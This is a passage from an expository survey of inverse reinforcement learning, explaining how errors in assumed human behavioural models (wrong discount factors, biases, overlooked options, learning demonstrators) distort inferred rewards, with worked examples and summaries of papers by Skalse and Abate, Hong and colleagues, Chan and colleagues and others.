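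Some recent methods allow for false beliefs but make other assumptions about how people choose. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) uses a model in which attention takes effort and people choose how much to give. An observer who doesn't know the person's beliefs can then infer part of the reward, but only some features of the rest. If the whole reward is known, the observer can infer the beliefs too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar idea to people who rate the behaviour of AI systems. A low rating may mean that the evaluator disliked what the system did or misunderstood it, so Lang and Forré propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs about what it did.

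Betting doesn't separate wants from beliefs either. Suppose a man is in a drug trial, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. Her bets on his recovery won't show this directly, because money may be worth more or less to her if he stays ill. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes asking her about something related that doesn't matter to her in itself. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) uses the example of whether the husband received the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so bets that apply only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't, reveal how likely she thinks it is in each case that he received the drug.

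Suppose these bets show that she thinks there is a 60% chance that he took the drug if he recovers and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If she also knows that half of the patients receive the drug, her estimate $r$ of his chance of recovery must satisfy $0.6r + 0.2(1-r) = 0.5$, which gives 75%. The method would fail if the drug had side effects, because she would then care whether he had taken it even after learning whether he had recovered.

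## Theory: what a wrong behavioural model does to the inferred reward

Since the observer cannot determine the behavioural model from behaviour, they have to assume one, and it will usually be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that this misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, but insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Theorists have proved results that support each possibility, largely because they measure errors differently and consider different sets of reward functions.

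### How far apart two rewards are

Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, can be a misleading measure of an observer's error. Suppose somebody eating at a canteen has a reward of 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 1 for pie. An observer who infers 1, 2 and 3 ranks the lunches backwards, but has a much smaller error by this measure than one who infers 30, 20 and 10 and ranks them correctly.

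Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a STARC metric (short for "standardised reward comparison"). It compares two reward functions in three steps:

1. Standardise each reward function. Potential shaping and redistribution over next states leave the ranking of policies alone, so replace the reward function with the shortest one that these changes can produce, where length is the Euclidean distance from zero. In the canteen, which has only one state, this means subtracting the average reward, so 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1.
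2. Normalise the result by dividing it by its length, which removes the scale. This gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. If the standardised rewards are all zero, leave them as they are.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results, so that the answer lies between 0 and 1.

| Inferred rewards for soup, salad and pie | Euclidean distance from 3, 2, 1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 33.7 | 0 |
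| 3, 1, 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3, 0, 3 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.8 | 1 |

A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also bounds the harm from using the wrong reward. If somebody replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, the loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such replacement would lose a lot of true reward. Any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

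By Skalse and Abate's formula, orthogonal, or unrelated, rewards are 0.71 apart, as in the fourth row of the table. Skalse and Abate nevertheless describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal. An observer can get a distance of 0.5 without watching anybody, by inferring that the customer has no preferences.

A STARC distance applies only to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. EPIC, an older and more widely used measure, does not depend on the transition probabilities, but redistribution can change the EPIC distance between two rewards. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well can be almost as far apart as EPIC allows, so by that measure all the standard models would fail even when they are correct.

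### A definition of robustness

Let $f$ again be the model that the observer assumes and $g$ the process that really produces the behaviour. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart. Here $R_2$ is the true reward and $R_1$ is one that the observer might infer from the behaviour.
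2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart, so the observer would also get close to the truth if the model were correct. Without this condition, a model that confuses two very different rewards could pass just because real demonstrators happen never to show the policy that the two rewards share.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce. Otherwise the observer might find no reward that fits.
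4. $f$ and $g$ are different. This only prevents people from calling a correct model robust to itself.

The conditions fail if even one pair of the reward functions under consideration violates them. Skalse and Abate (2023) used an earlier version without distances in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. There, the criterion was whether the inferred reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, or exactly the same ranking of all policies.

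If a model's own ambiguity is harmless, the model is $\epsilon$-robust exactly when the real demonstrator always acts as the model predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. When the demonstrator acts this way, the observer infers that nearby reward or one equivalent to it. Conversely, if the model is robust, the reward the observer infers is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, so it is the nearby reward that the condition requires. Villin and colleagues' bound for slightly mistaken demonstrators depends on a similar condition.

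### Which departures are harmless

The 2023 paper works out which demonstrators each standard model can tolerate, apart from those it already describes:

| Assumed model | Observer still gets the optimal policies right | Observer still gets the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nobody else | Nobody |
| Boltzmann rationality | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with any other temperature |
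| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy demonstrators who give randomness any other weight |

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification, because the observer assumes that the demonstrator takes all the optimal actions and no others. Any departure from this assumption makes the observer count a suboptimal action as optimal or exclude an optimal one.

The Boltzmann model does better. Suppose the canteen customer has soup on 90% of days and otherwise picks salad or pie at random. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that soup is the favourite but wrongly concludes that salad and pie are equally good. The STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true reward is 0.26.

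A maximum causal entropy demonstrator can mislead a Boltzmann observer even about the best policy. In the stop-or-go example, suppose $x$, the reward in state 2, is really 1. Stopping is better, since it is worth 1 and going on is worth 0.9. But a maximum causal entropy demonstrator also values having two options in state 2, so it goes on 63% of the time. A Boltzmann observer would infer that $x = 1.69$ and that going on is better.

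An unknown temperature is harmless only in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator. Boltzmann observers who assumed temperatures of 1 and 0.5 inferred $x = 2.65$ and $x = 1.88$, both of which make going on better than stopping. If going on instead led to state 2 only half the time and otherwise ended the process with no reward, it would be worth 1.19 for $x = 2.65$ but 0.85 for $x = 1.88$, so the first observer would advise going on and the second would advise stopping.

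### Slightly wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that no standard model guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Their 2024 paper shows that, in the worst case, even a nearly correct value does not give a nearly correct ranking, although they had presumed it would. If actions have some effect on what happens next, no standard model is $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one. The same is true of transition probabilities.

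To see why, consider somebody deciding whether to enrol on a course. Staying at home has a reward of 0. Their discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. Compare two possible sets of rewards:

- Enrolling has a reward of −89, and the next step has a reward of 100.
- Enrolling has a reward of 89, and the next step has a reward of −100.

With a discount factor of 0.89, the course is worth 0 under both sets of rewards, so the person behaves identically and the observer must make the same inference. With a discount factor of 0.9, the course is worth 1 under the first set and −1 under the second, so the two sets have opposite rankings and a STARC distance of 1. The distances from any inferred reward to the two sets add up to at least 1, so the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

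This argument judges the result by the observer's discount factor, but the problem remains if we judge it by the person's own. The observer's model predicts the same behaviour for a reward of −90 followed by 100 as for 90 followed by −100, because both are worth 0 at the observer's discount factor of 0.9. At the person's discount factor of 0.89, they are worth −1 and 1. The general proof covers any environment where actions matter. It finds a reward that does not affect behaviour under one discount factor but does under another, and compares it with its negative.

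If the person's discount factor were 0.899, the rewards of −89.9 and 100 would be worth only 0.1 to the observer instead of 1. The STARC distance between these rewards and their opposites would still be 1, because normalising removes the difference in size. This is why the theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors.

For transition probabilities, the trick is to attach rewards to rare outcomes. Suppose a walker on an icy path slips sideways on 1% of steps. A reward of 1 for every step has the same average as a reward of −1 for a normal step and 199 for a slip. The walker therefore behaves the same way under both. On dry ground, where nobody slips, the first reward favours walking and the second favours staying put. An observer who wrongly believes the path was dry sees the same behaviour in either case, so the reward they infer can't be close to both.

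### Small changes in the policy

Skalse and Abate show that a model that always predicts nearly the right policy is safe only if it always maps rewards that are far apart to policies that are far apart. No continuous model does this when the distance between rewards is measured by STARC distance. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous, so neither has this property.

If a Boltzmann-rational person with a temperature of 1 values tea 0.01 more than coffee, they choose tea 50.25% of the time. Someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Changing the probability of choosing tea by half a percentage point is therefore enough to make the observer infer the opposite preference, which puts the inferred reward at a STARC distance of 1 from the true one.

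Skalse and Abate agree that rewards this close to zero are unlikely. But excluding small reward functions does not solve the problem, because adding 1,000 to the rewards for both drinks makes the reward function large without affecting the choice. A lower limit on the standardised reward would rule out this construction, but it would assume that people are never nearly indifferent.

The harm in this example is also small, since each wrong drink lowers the person's reward by only 0.01. STARC gives the error the worst possible score because tea and coffee are the only options, and 0.01 is the whole gap between the best policy and the worst.

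### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. In their setting, the reward depends on a list of unknown numbers $\theta$, and the observer chooses the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure error in the reward by the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true $\theta$, and error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much worse the model predicts the demonstrator's actions, on average, than the demonstrator's real policy does.

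Hong and colleagues also show that an almost exactly correct behavioural model can lead to a badly wrong estimate of $\theta$. Suppose actions are settings on a dial from 0 to 1. A demonstrator with $\theta$ near 0 prefers low settings, and one with $\theta$ near 1 prefers high settings. The observer records a single action, a setting of 1, and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But the demonstrator may have a bias that, when $\theta$ is near 0, makes them a billion times more drawn to settings in a tiny window around 1. An observer who knew this would infer that $\theta$ is near 0. If the window is narrow enough, the demonstrator hardly ever chooses a setting inside it, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, as long as actions are continuous.

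They consider it unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. A demonstrator with that bias would also almost never produce that record.

Their positive result rules out such demonstrators by assuming strong log-concavity. As $\theta$ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least some positive number $c$. Then

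$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\Bigl[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\bigr) \Bigr],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model and $\pi^*$ the real one. The average on the right covers the states the demonstrator visits.

The published proof has a gap. It drops a term on the grounds that a KL divergence cannot be negative, but the term averages over the wrong actions to be a KL divergence. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let $M(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that the observer's model gives to the demonstrator's actions:

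1. The observer picks the $\tilde\theta$ that makes $M$ largest. Because $M$ curves downwards, $M(\theta^*)$ is lower than $M(\tilde\theta)$ by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$.
2. No model predicts the demonstrator's actions better on average than the real policy does, so $M(\tilde\theta)$ is at most the real policy's average log-probability.
3. The squared error is therefore at most $2/c$ times the gap between the real policy's average and $M(\theta^*)$. That gap is the KL divergence.

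For example, let $\theta$ be the value of the bus minus the value of the bicycle to the commuter, with a true value of 0.7. The Boltzmann model predicts that they take the bus on 67% of days, but out of habit they take it on only 60%. The observer therefore infers that $\theta = 0.41$, a squared error of 0.087. The KL divergence is 0.010. If the observer knows that $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, then $c$ is 0.197 and the bound is 0.10, only a little above the actual error. If $\theta$ could be anywhere between −3 and 3, the bound rises to 0.45. Without any limits on $\theta$, the assumption fails, because a commuter who almost always takes the bus would hardly change their behaviour if the bus became more valuable to them.

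Log-concavity can also fail when an action serves two purposes. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid where moving up is best if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the demonstrator move up then supports two separate ranges of $\theta$.

They also bound the KL divergence for an observer with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. These bounds grow in proportion to the mistake but are loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, the bound is 3.6, about 360 times the divergence in the commuter example.

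Their experiments gave better results than these limits guarantee. In three small grids, simulated demonstrators could walk past lava to a distant goal or take a nearer reward of 1. The observer had to infer the value of the goal. Some demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, while others discounted the future too heavily. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished training. In all these tests, errors in the inferred reward were small when KL divergences were small.

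Hong and colleagues then collected landings by ten people, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the group and treated the program's policy as the true human policy. As they moved the observer's model from a near-optimal pilot towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell. The model in this test improved by blending directly into the policy treated as correct, but a researcher's successive guesses about psychology may not improve so smoothly.

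### Why the conclusions differ

In each of these experiments, the observer had to infer only one number. The course example needs at least two unknown rewards, so that a change in one can offset a change in the other. If the observer already knows that the course brings a reward of 100, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.89 merely changes the inferred reward for enrolling from −89 to −90.

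Strong log-concavity rules out such offsetting changes in general. Under the Boltzmann model, potential shaping does not change the log-probabilities, so $c$ would have to be zero. The assumption therefore cannot hold if the observer lets the reward for every step vary freely. Hong and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate issue from misspecification and assume that only one $\theta$ fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is seldom true. The course example supports them, since rewards whose ambiguity is harmless under one discount factor give opposite rankings under another.

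The choice of distance matters too. In the tea example, mistaking one preference for the other produces a squared error of only 0.0004 in the difference between the rewards. Hong and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because people often want to use an inferred reward in environments they can't foresee, and some environments would magnify even a tiny error. Unlike Euclidean distance, STARC measures the consequences for behaviour, but only in one specified environment.

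### Options the demonstrator did not consider

A behavioural model can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

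Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava. Each person chose the best route from one set, while the robot assumed that they had chosen from another. The researchers then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake they tried, but the averages differed greatly:

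| Was the best route available to the person? | The robot's set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Overlaps with the person's | −0.001 |
| No | Contains all the person's routes and more | 0.228 |
| No | Contains the best route but lacks some of the person's | 2.059 |

The worst single loss in the last row was 24.7. When the robot's set lacks some of the person's options, the chosen route may be the worst one left in the set, and the robot then concludes that the person wanted a long walk through lava. If the set contains all the person's options, and the person had more than one, it always includes a route worse than the chosen one. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few.

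Assuming the wrong choice set can also help by luck. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same option from the real set and the assumed one, and if swapping the two sets would be equally likely, because every loss then has a matching gain. But real oversights need not be symmetrical. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and overlooked one that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot inferred the wrong reward and lost 0.666.

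### Demonstrations from a different environment

The worst-case theorem about transition probabilities concerns what the demonstrator wants. The prospects are better for an observer who only needs to perform well. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that uses the maximum causal entropy method to match how often an expert visits each state, although the expert acted in an environment with different transition probabilities. The reward depends only on the state. Compared with learning from an expert in the learner's own environment, the loss is at most

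$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $d$ is the largest total difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any one action.

Suppose an expert drives on an icy road. Turning leads to the destination, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, but on 10% of trips the car slides into a ditch, which gives −1 at every later step. The learner's road is dry, so turning always works, but it can also drive straight into the ditch. To match the expert's record, the learner deliberately drives into the ditch on 10% of trips. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces its expected return from 9 to 7.2. The bound, which Viano and colleagues call tight, allows a loss of 18, the whole gap between always reaching the destination and always ending up in the ditch. Losses in this example do grow in proportion to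 the mismatch, but they are only a tenth as large as the bound.

The proposed remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes control 10% of the time, it accounts for all the trips into the ditch, so the learner always turns and loses nothing. In tests on grids, this method generally did better than the standard one when the expert's environment was noisier than the learner's, and sometimes slightly worse when the two environments were similar. The researcher needs a rough idea of the mismatch to set the opponent's strength.

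### Worst cases and ordinary people

A worst-case theorem shows that no guarantee covers every reward function, but not how often people have rewards like 89 followed by −100, or a reward of 199 for slipping on ice. Skalse and Abate note that their definition also works for a restricted set of likely rewards. If the true reward has a 95% chance of being in the set, the observer searches only within it, and the behavioural model is robust on that set, then the inferred reward is close to the true one with a probability of at least 95%. Some restrictions remove the problem entirely. For example, if only one step in the process has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. But choosing a realistic set requires evidence about which rewards people are likely to have, and the theorems don't contain any.

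In the gym example, a slightly wrong discount factor causes only small errors in the inferred rewards. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational gym-goer has a discount factor of 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer knows that going home has a reward of 0 and the benefits have a reward of 30. The observer then infers rewards of −1.11 for buying a membership and −16.3 for exercising, while the true rewards are −1 and −16.

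However, people may depart substantially from the standard models. If the gym-goer is instead the Boltzmann version of a naive hyperbolic discounter, the same observer infers a reward of 1 for buying and −28 for exercising. The observer would advise them to buy a membership and go home, although exercising would be best for them under their true rewards and a discount factor of 0.9.

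## Simulated demonstrators with biases written in by hand

The theorems don't establish how much harm a wrong behavioural model does in ordinary cases. Researchers can measure this by simulating the demonstrator. They choose a reward function and a bias, compute how an agent with both would act, and give the behaviour to an inference program. Because they chose the reward, they can check the program's answer against it. They can also change the program's assumptions about the bias while keeping the behaviour the same.

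*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why experiments on people can't easily replace these simulations. An experimenter can't give somebody a single bias of known strength, because real people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has discovered. The experimenter also doesn't know people's true rewards. Asking them would require assumptions about how their biases affect their answers, and if those assumptions were wrong, the experimenter might never find out.

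### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled agents who discount hyperbolically, have false beliefs, or both. The value that an agent gives to an action $d$ steps in the future is

$$U_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + E\bigl[U_{d+1}(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $k$ measures impatience. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\alpha U_0(s,a))$, as in the Boltzmann model. To look ahead, it must also predict its own next action, $a'$. A naive agent predicts this using a delay of $d+1$, as if it would still see things from today's point of view. A sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, which is how it will really choose when the time comes. If the agent is unsure about the world, it averages over the possibilities according to its own beliefs, which it updates as it sees more.

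In their main example, a diner walks through a small grid of streets that contains a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Suppose the café is worth 24 and a donut is worth 10. One donut store is 3 steps away, and the other is 4 steps away on the shortest route to the café, which takes 6 steps. With $k = 1$, a naive diner values the café at 24/7 = 3.4 and the nearest donut at 10/4 = 2.5, so they set off for the café. At the door of the second donut store, the diner goes in, because a donut is now worth 10 and the café, still 2 steps away, is worth 24/3 = 8. A sophisticated diner foresees that the short route would end with a donut, which is worth 10/5 = 2 from the start, so they take an 8-step detour to the café, which is worth 24/9 = 2.7.

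An optimal agent would not take the naive diner's walk. If it wanted a donut, it would go to the nearer store, and if it preferred the café, it would keep walking. To explain the walk by random noise alone, an observer has to assume a lot of noise. If the observer allows for naive planning, they can infer that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30. Below 17.5, the diner would have gone straight to the nearest donut store, and above 30, they would have walked past the second one.

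A false belief could also explain the sophisticated diner's detour. If the detour goes past the noodle shop when it is closed, the diner may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The observer therefore has to consider the diner's beliefs when inferring their rewards. A diner who was sure the shop was open must like noodles a lot to have gone that way, but if the diner knew it was closed, the observer can't tell from the walk how much they like noodles.

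Evans and colleagues' program computes the probability of many combinations of rewards, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planning. They gave it three of a diner's walks, two ending at a donut store and one at a café. It computed a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, even though the diner chose donuts more often. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

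These walks had no true reward, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's answers with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the diner was well informed and had seen the diner go to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive diner's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best for the sophisticated diner's. Another 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking the second donut store better, more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

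Fifty people then saw the same three walks as the program, and 54% of them thought that the diner preferred the café. This is weak evidence of agreement with the program's 59%, although Evans and colleagues present the two figures as close. With so few people, 54% can't be distinguished from an even split. (Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for a 95% interval it should be about 14.) The two percentages also measure different things, a share of people and a probability. If all 50 people had thought the café was 59% likely to be the favourite, and had given the more likely answer, they would all have chosen it. Evans and colleagues want researchers to find a better standard than human judgement.

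### A better model that predicts worse

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a simulation in which allowing for a bias clearly helps. Someone has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer who assumes the person acts optimally, with some noise, is very confident that the person doesn't think the task is worth the effort. When the person finally does it, this observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns almost to the original estimate. An observer who also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

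But they warn that a richer model can still lead to the wrong reward if it is slightly inaccurate. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, it gets only 98 right. An observer who picks the model with more correct predictions will wrongly conclude that the person enjoys boring work, and will expect them to carry on with it even after a short cut to the goal appears.

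One objection is that people working towards a goal go about it differently from people who enjoy the work, so the right model should fit better once the observer looks at the details. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but not reassuring. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet language models built on trees had predicted the next word less well than models that treated sentences as chains of words. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100, and focusing on getting those right.

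### Eight biases

Chan and colleagues compared many biases in the same environments. They wrote each one as a change to the Bellman equation:

| Bias | How the demonstrator departs from optimality |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Sometimes chooses worse actions |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of actions are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chances of good or bad results |
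| Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger rewards, and weighs losses and gains differently |
| Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Has too low a discount factor |
| Short planning horizon | Ignores everything after a fixed number of steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future especially steeply |

Chan and colleagues began with 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. The reward in three of the states could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 actions and calculated the probability of every reward function. They scored the result by its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer who had seen nothing would give each reward function a probability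 of 1/64 and score 4.16.

In one test, the observer assumed that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 0.1, whatever its real bias. The results were sometimes worse than making no inference, because a wrong model can make the observer confident in a false reward function. For example, an observer who is 99% sure of a false reward function and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other 63 scores 8.75.

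In a small grid, a demonstrator who plans only four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would go there only if the distant reward were not much larger, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that it is not. More observations of the same kind would make the observer more certain of this false conclusion.

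In many cases, the observer inferred rewards much better by assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength than by assuming Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor. These results are averages over a short list of possible rewards, so they don't conflict with the worst-case theorems about slightly wrong discount factors. They suggest that a rough psychological model may be useful even though it comes with no guarantee.

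### Why a biased demonstrator can reveal more

When the observer knew the exact bias and had enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with an optimal demonstrator. Chan and colleagues had expected optimal demonstrators to be the easiest to learn from. The observer did best with strong optimists, who would treat an even chance between outcomes worth 1 and 0 as a 96% chance of getting the 1. It did next best with demonstrators who treated all possible results of an action as almost equally likely, the opposite of an illusion of control.

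This comparison favours the biased demonstrators, because Chan and colleagues tried many strengths of each bias and used the best one in their statistical test, whereas an optimal demonstrator has no bias to adjust. Many strengths, especially the extreme ones, made inference harder. The experiment therefore shows that biased behaviour can be more informative than optimal behaviour, but not that a typical biased person's behaviour is.

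The explanation is that behaviour reveals a reward only if a different reward would have led to different behaviour. Chan and colleagues measure this by the mutual information between the reward and the policy,

$$I(R;\pi) = H(R) - H(R \mid \pi),$$

where $H(R)$ is the observer's uncertainty about the reward beforehand and $H(R \mid \pi)$ is what remains after seeing the policy. If the same policy is optimal for every candidate reward, an optimal demonstrator reveals nothing.

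In one grid, the demonstrator crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice to reach one of two goals. An optimal demonstrator took a detour around a hole to a goal worth 4, whether the other goal was worth 0 or 1. A demonstrator who planned only five steps ahead headed for the lesser goal when it was worth 1 but not when it was worth 0, and so revealed that goal's value. When one goal was worth 4 and the other 1, an optimal demonstrator next to a hole moved away from it whichever goal was better. An optimistic demonstrator risked falling in and headed for the better goal, and so revealed which goal that was.

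Short-sightedness can also hide information, because a demonstrator who can't see a distant goal will act the same way whatever that goal is worth. Which bias helps therefore depends on what the observer wants to know.

Chan and colleagues prove that an irrational demonstrator's advantage over an optimal one can be as large as possible. In their example, the same action is best whatever the reward, so an optimal demonstrator always takes it and the observer learns nothing about the reward. An irrational demonstrator follows a different policy for each possible reward, so the observer can identify the reward from its behaviour. Nobody behaves like this, but Chan and colleagues prove the same result for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, provided that the observer knows exactly how often the demonstrator makes each mistake.

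They also simulated a driver merging into a lane with two slower cars. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed, and guessing would score 1.386, where lower is better. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever their weight, and the observer scored 1.383, hardly better than guessing. With drivers who planned three steps ahead, the observer scored 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four weights down to two. These drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour was informative about the weight but a poor model to imitate. A second inference method also did much better with the short-sighted drivers, but this is weaker evidence because Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights.

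Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found a similar effect in one-off decisions between two options. They prove that preferences are easier to identify when the decision-maker is less certain of the facts. For instance, a doctor who sees only clear test results will treat the sick and send the healthy home, however they weigh missing a disease against treating a healthy person. The doctor's choices in borderline cases show how they weigh the two mistakes. Uncertain decisions can also let an observer identify the exact preferences of someone who doesn't decide optimally.

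### Inferring the bias from a known reward

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour is more informative. But an observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. One way to get one is to estimate people's biases in tasks where their rewards are known. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested this with simulated drivers who don't notice everything on the road.

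The drivers gain 100 for reaching their destination, lose 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lose 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice makes them slip sideways 40% of the time. Each driver plans as if only some of these objects existed. Which ones a driver notices depends on how much noticing them would improve the plan, a penalty of 1 for each object noticed, and the driver's bias towards or against noticing cones, ice or parked cars. An observer who used ordinary IRL might conclude that a driver who overlooks ice doesn't mind the risk of crashing.

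Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases, each making five trips on each of 25 roads. They could estimate the bias about cones more accurately than the bias about parked cars, because the penalty for overlooking a cone is at most 10, and a bias of that size is enough to make a driver usually ignore it. The penalty for overlooking a parked car straight ahead is far larger, so drivers notice it with or without a bias of that size. The most dangerous biases may therefore be the hardest to detect, since people overcome them whenever the danger is obvious. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to simulated drivers in recorded traffic scenes.

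### Demonstrators who are still learning

All these demonstrators follow a fixed policy except the diners, who can learn which shops are open. People who are still learning what they like make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. An observer who ignores this learning will treat their early experiments as preferences.

Watching a film viewer settle on one genre doesn't show how much more they like it than the others. To infer the sizes of the rewards, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the viewer is Boltzmann-rational given their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true ones. The observer counts how often the viewer has picked each genre, then finds the rewards that would make a fully informed viewer choose in the same proportions. Suppose thrillers are worth 2, comedies 1 and horror films 0, and the temperature is 1. The viewer picks at random for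 the first 100 films and knows their own tastes after that. In expectation, an observer who sees 1,000 choices infers that thrillers are worth 0.91 more than comedies and 1.71 more than horror films. After 10,000 choices, the estimates are 0.99 and 1.97, close to the true differences of 1 and 2.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the viewer's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The bound is looser when the viewer rarely picks some genre, because the observer has little evidence about it. The theorem also requires the observer to assume the right temperature. An observer who assumed a temperature of 2 in this example would infer differences twice as large as the true ones, however much data it had.

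Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner believes at each moment, which may differ from the true rewards. Their observer watches a friend play slot machines but can't see the winnings. The friend has an estimate $\mu_a$ of the average payout of each machine $a$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_a$ about it, and picks the machine with probability

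$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $v$ is a fixed increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule approximates Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best.
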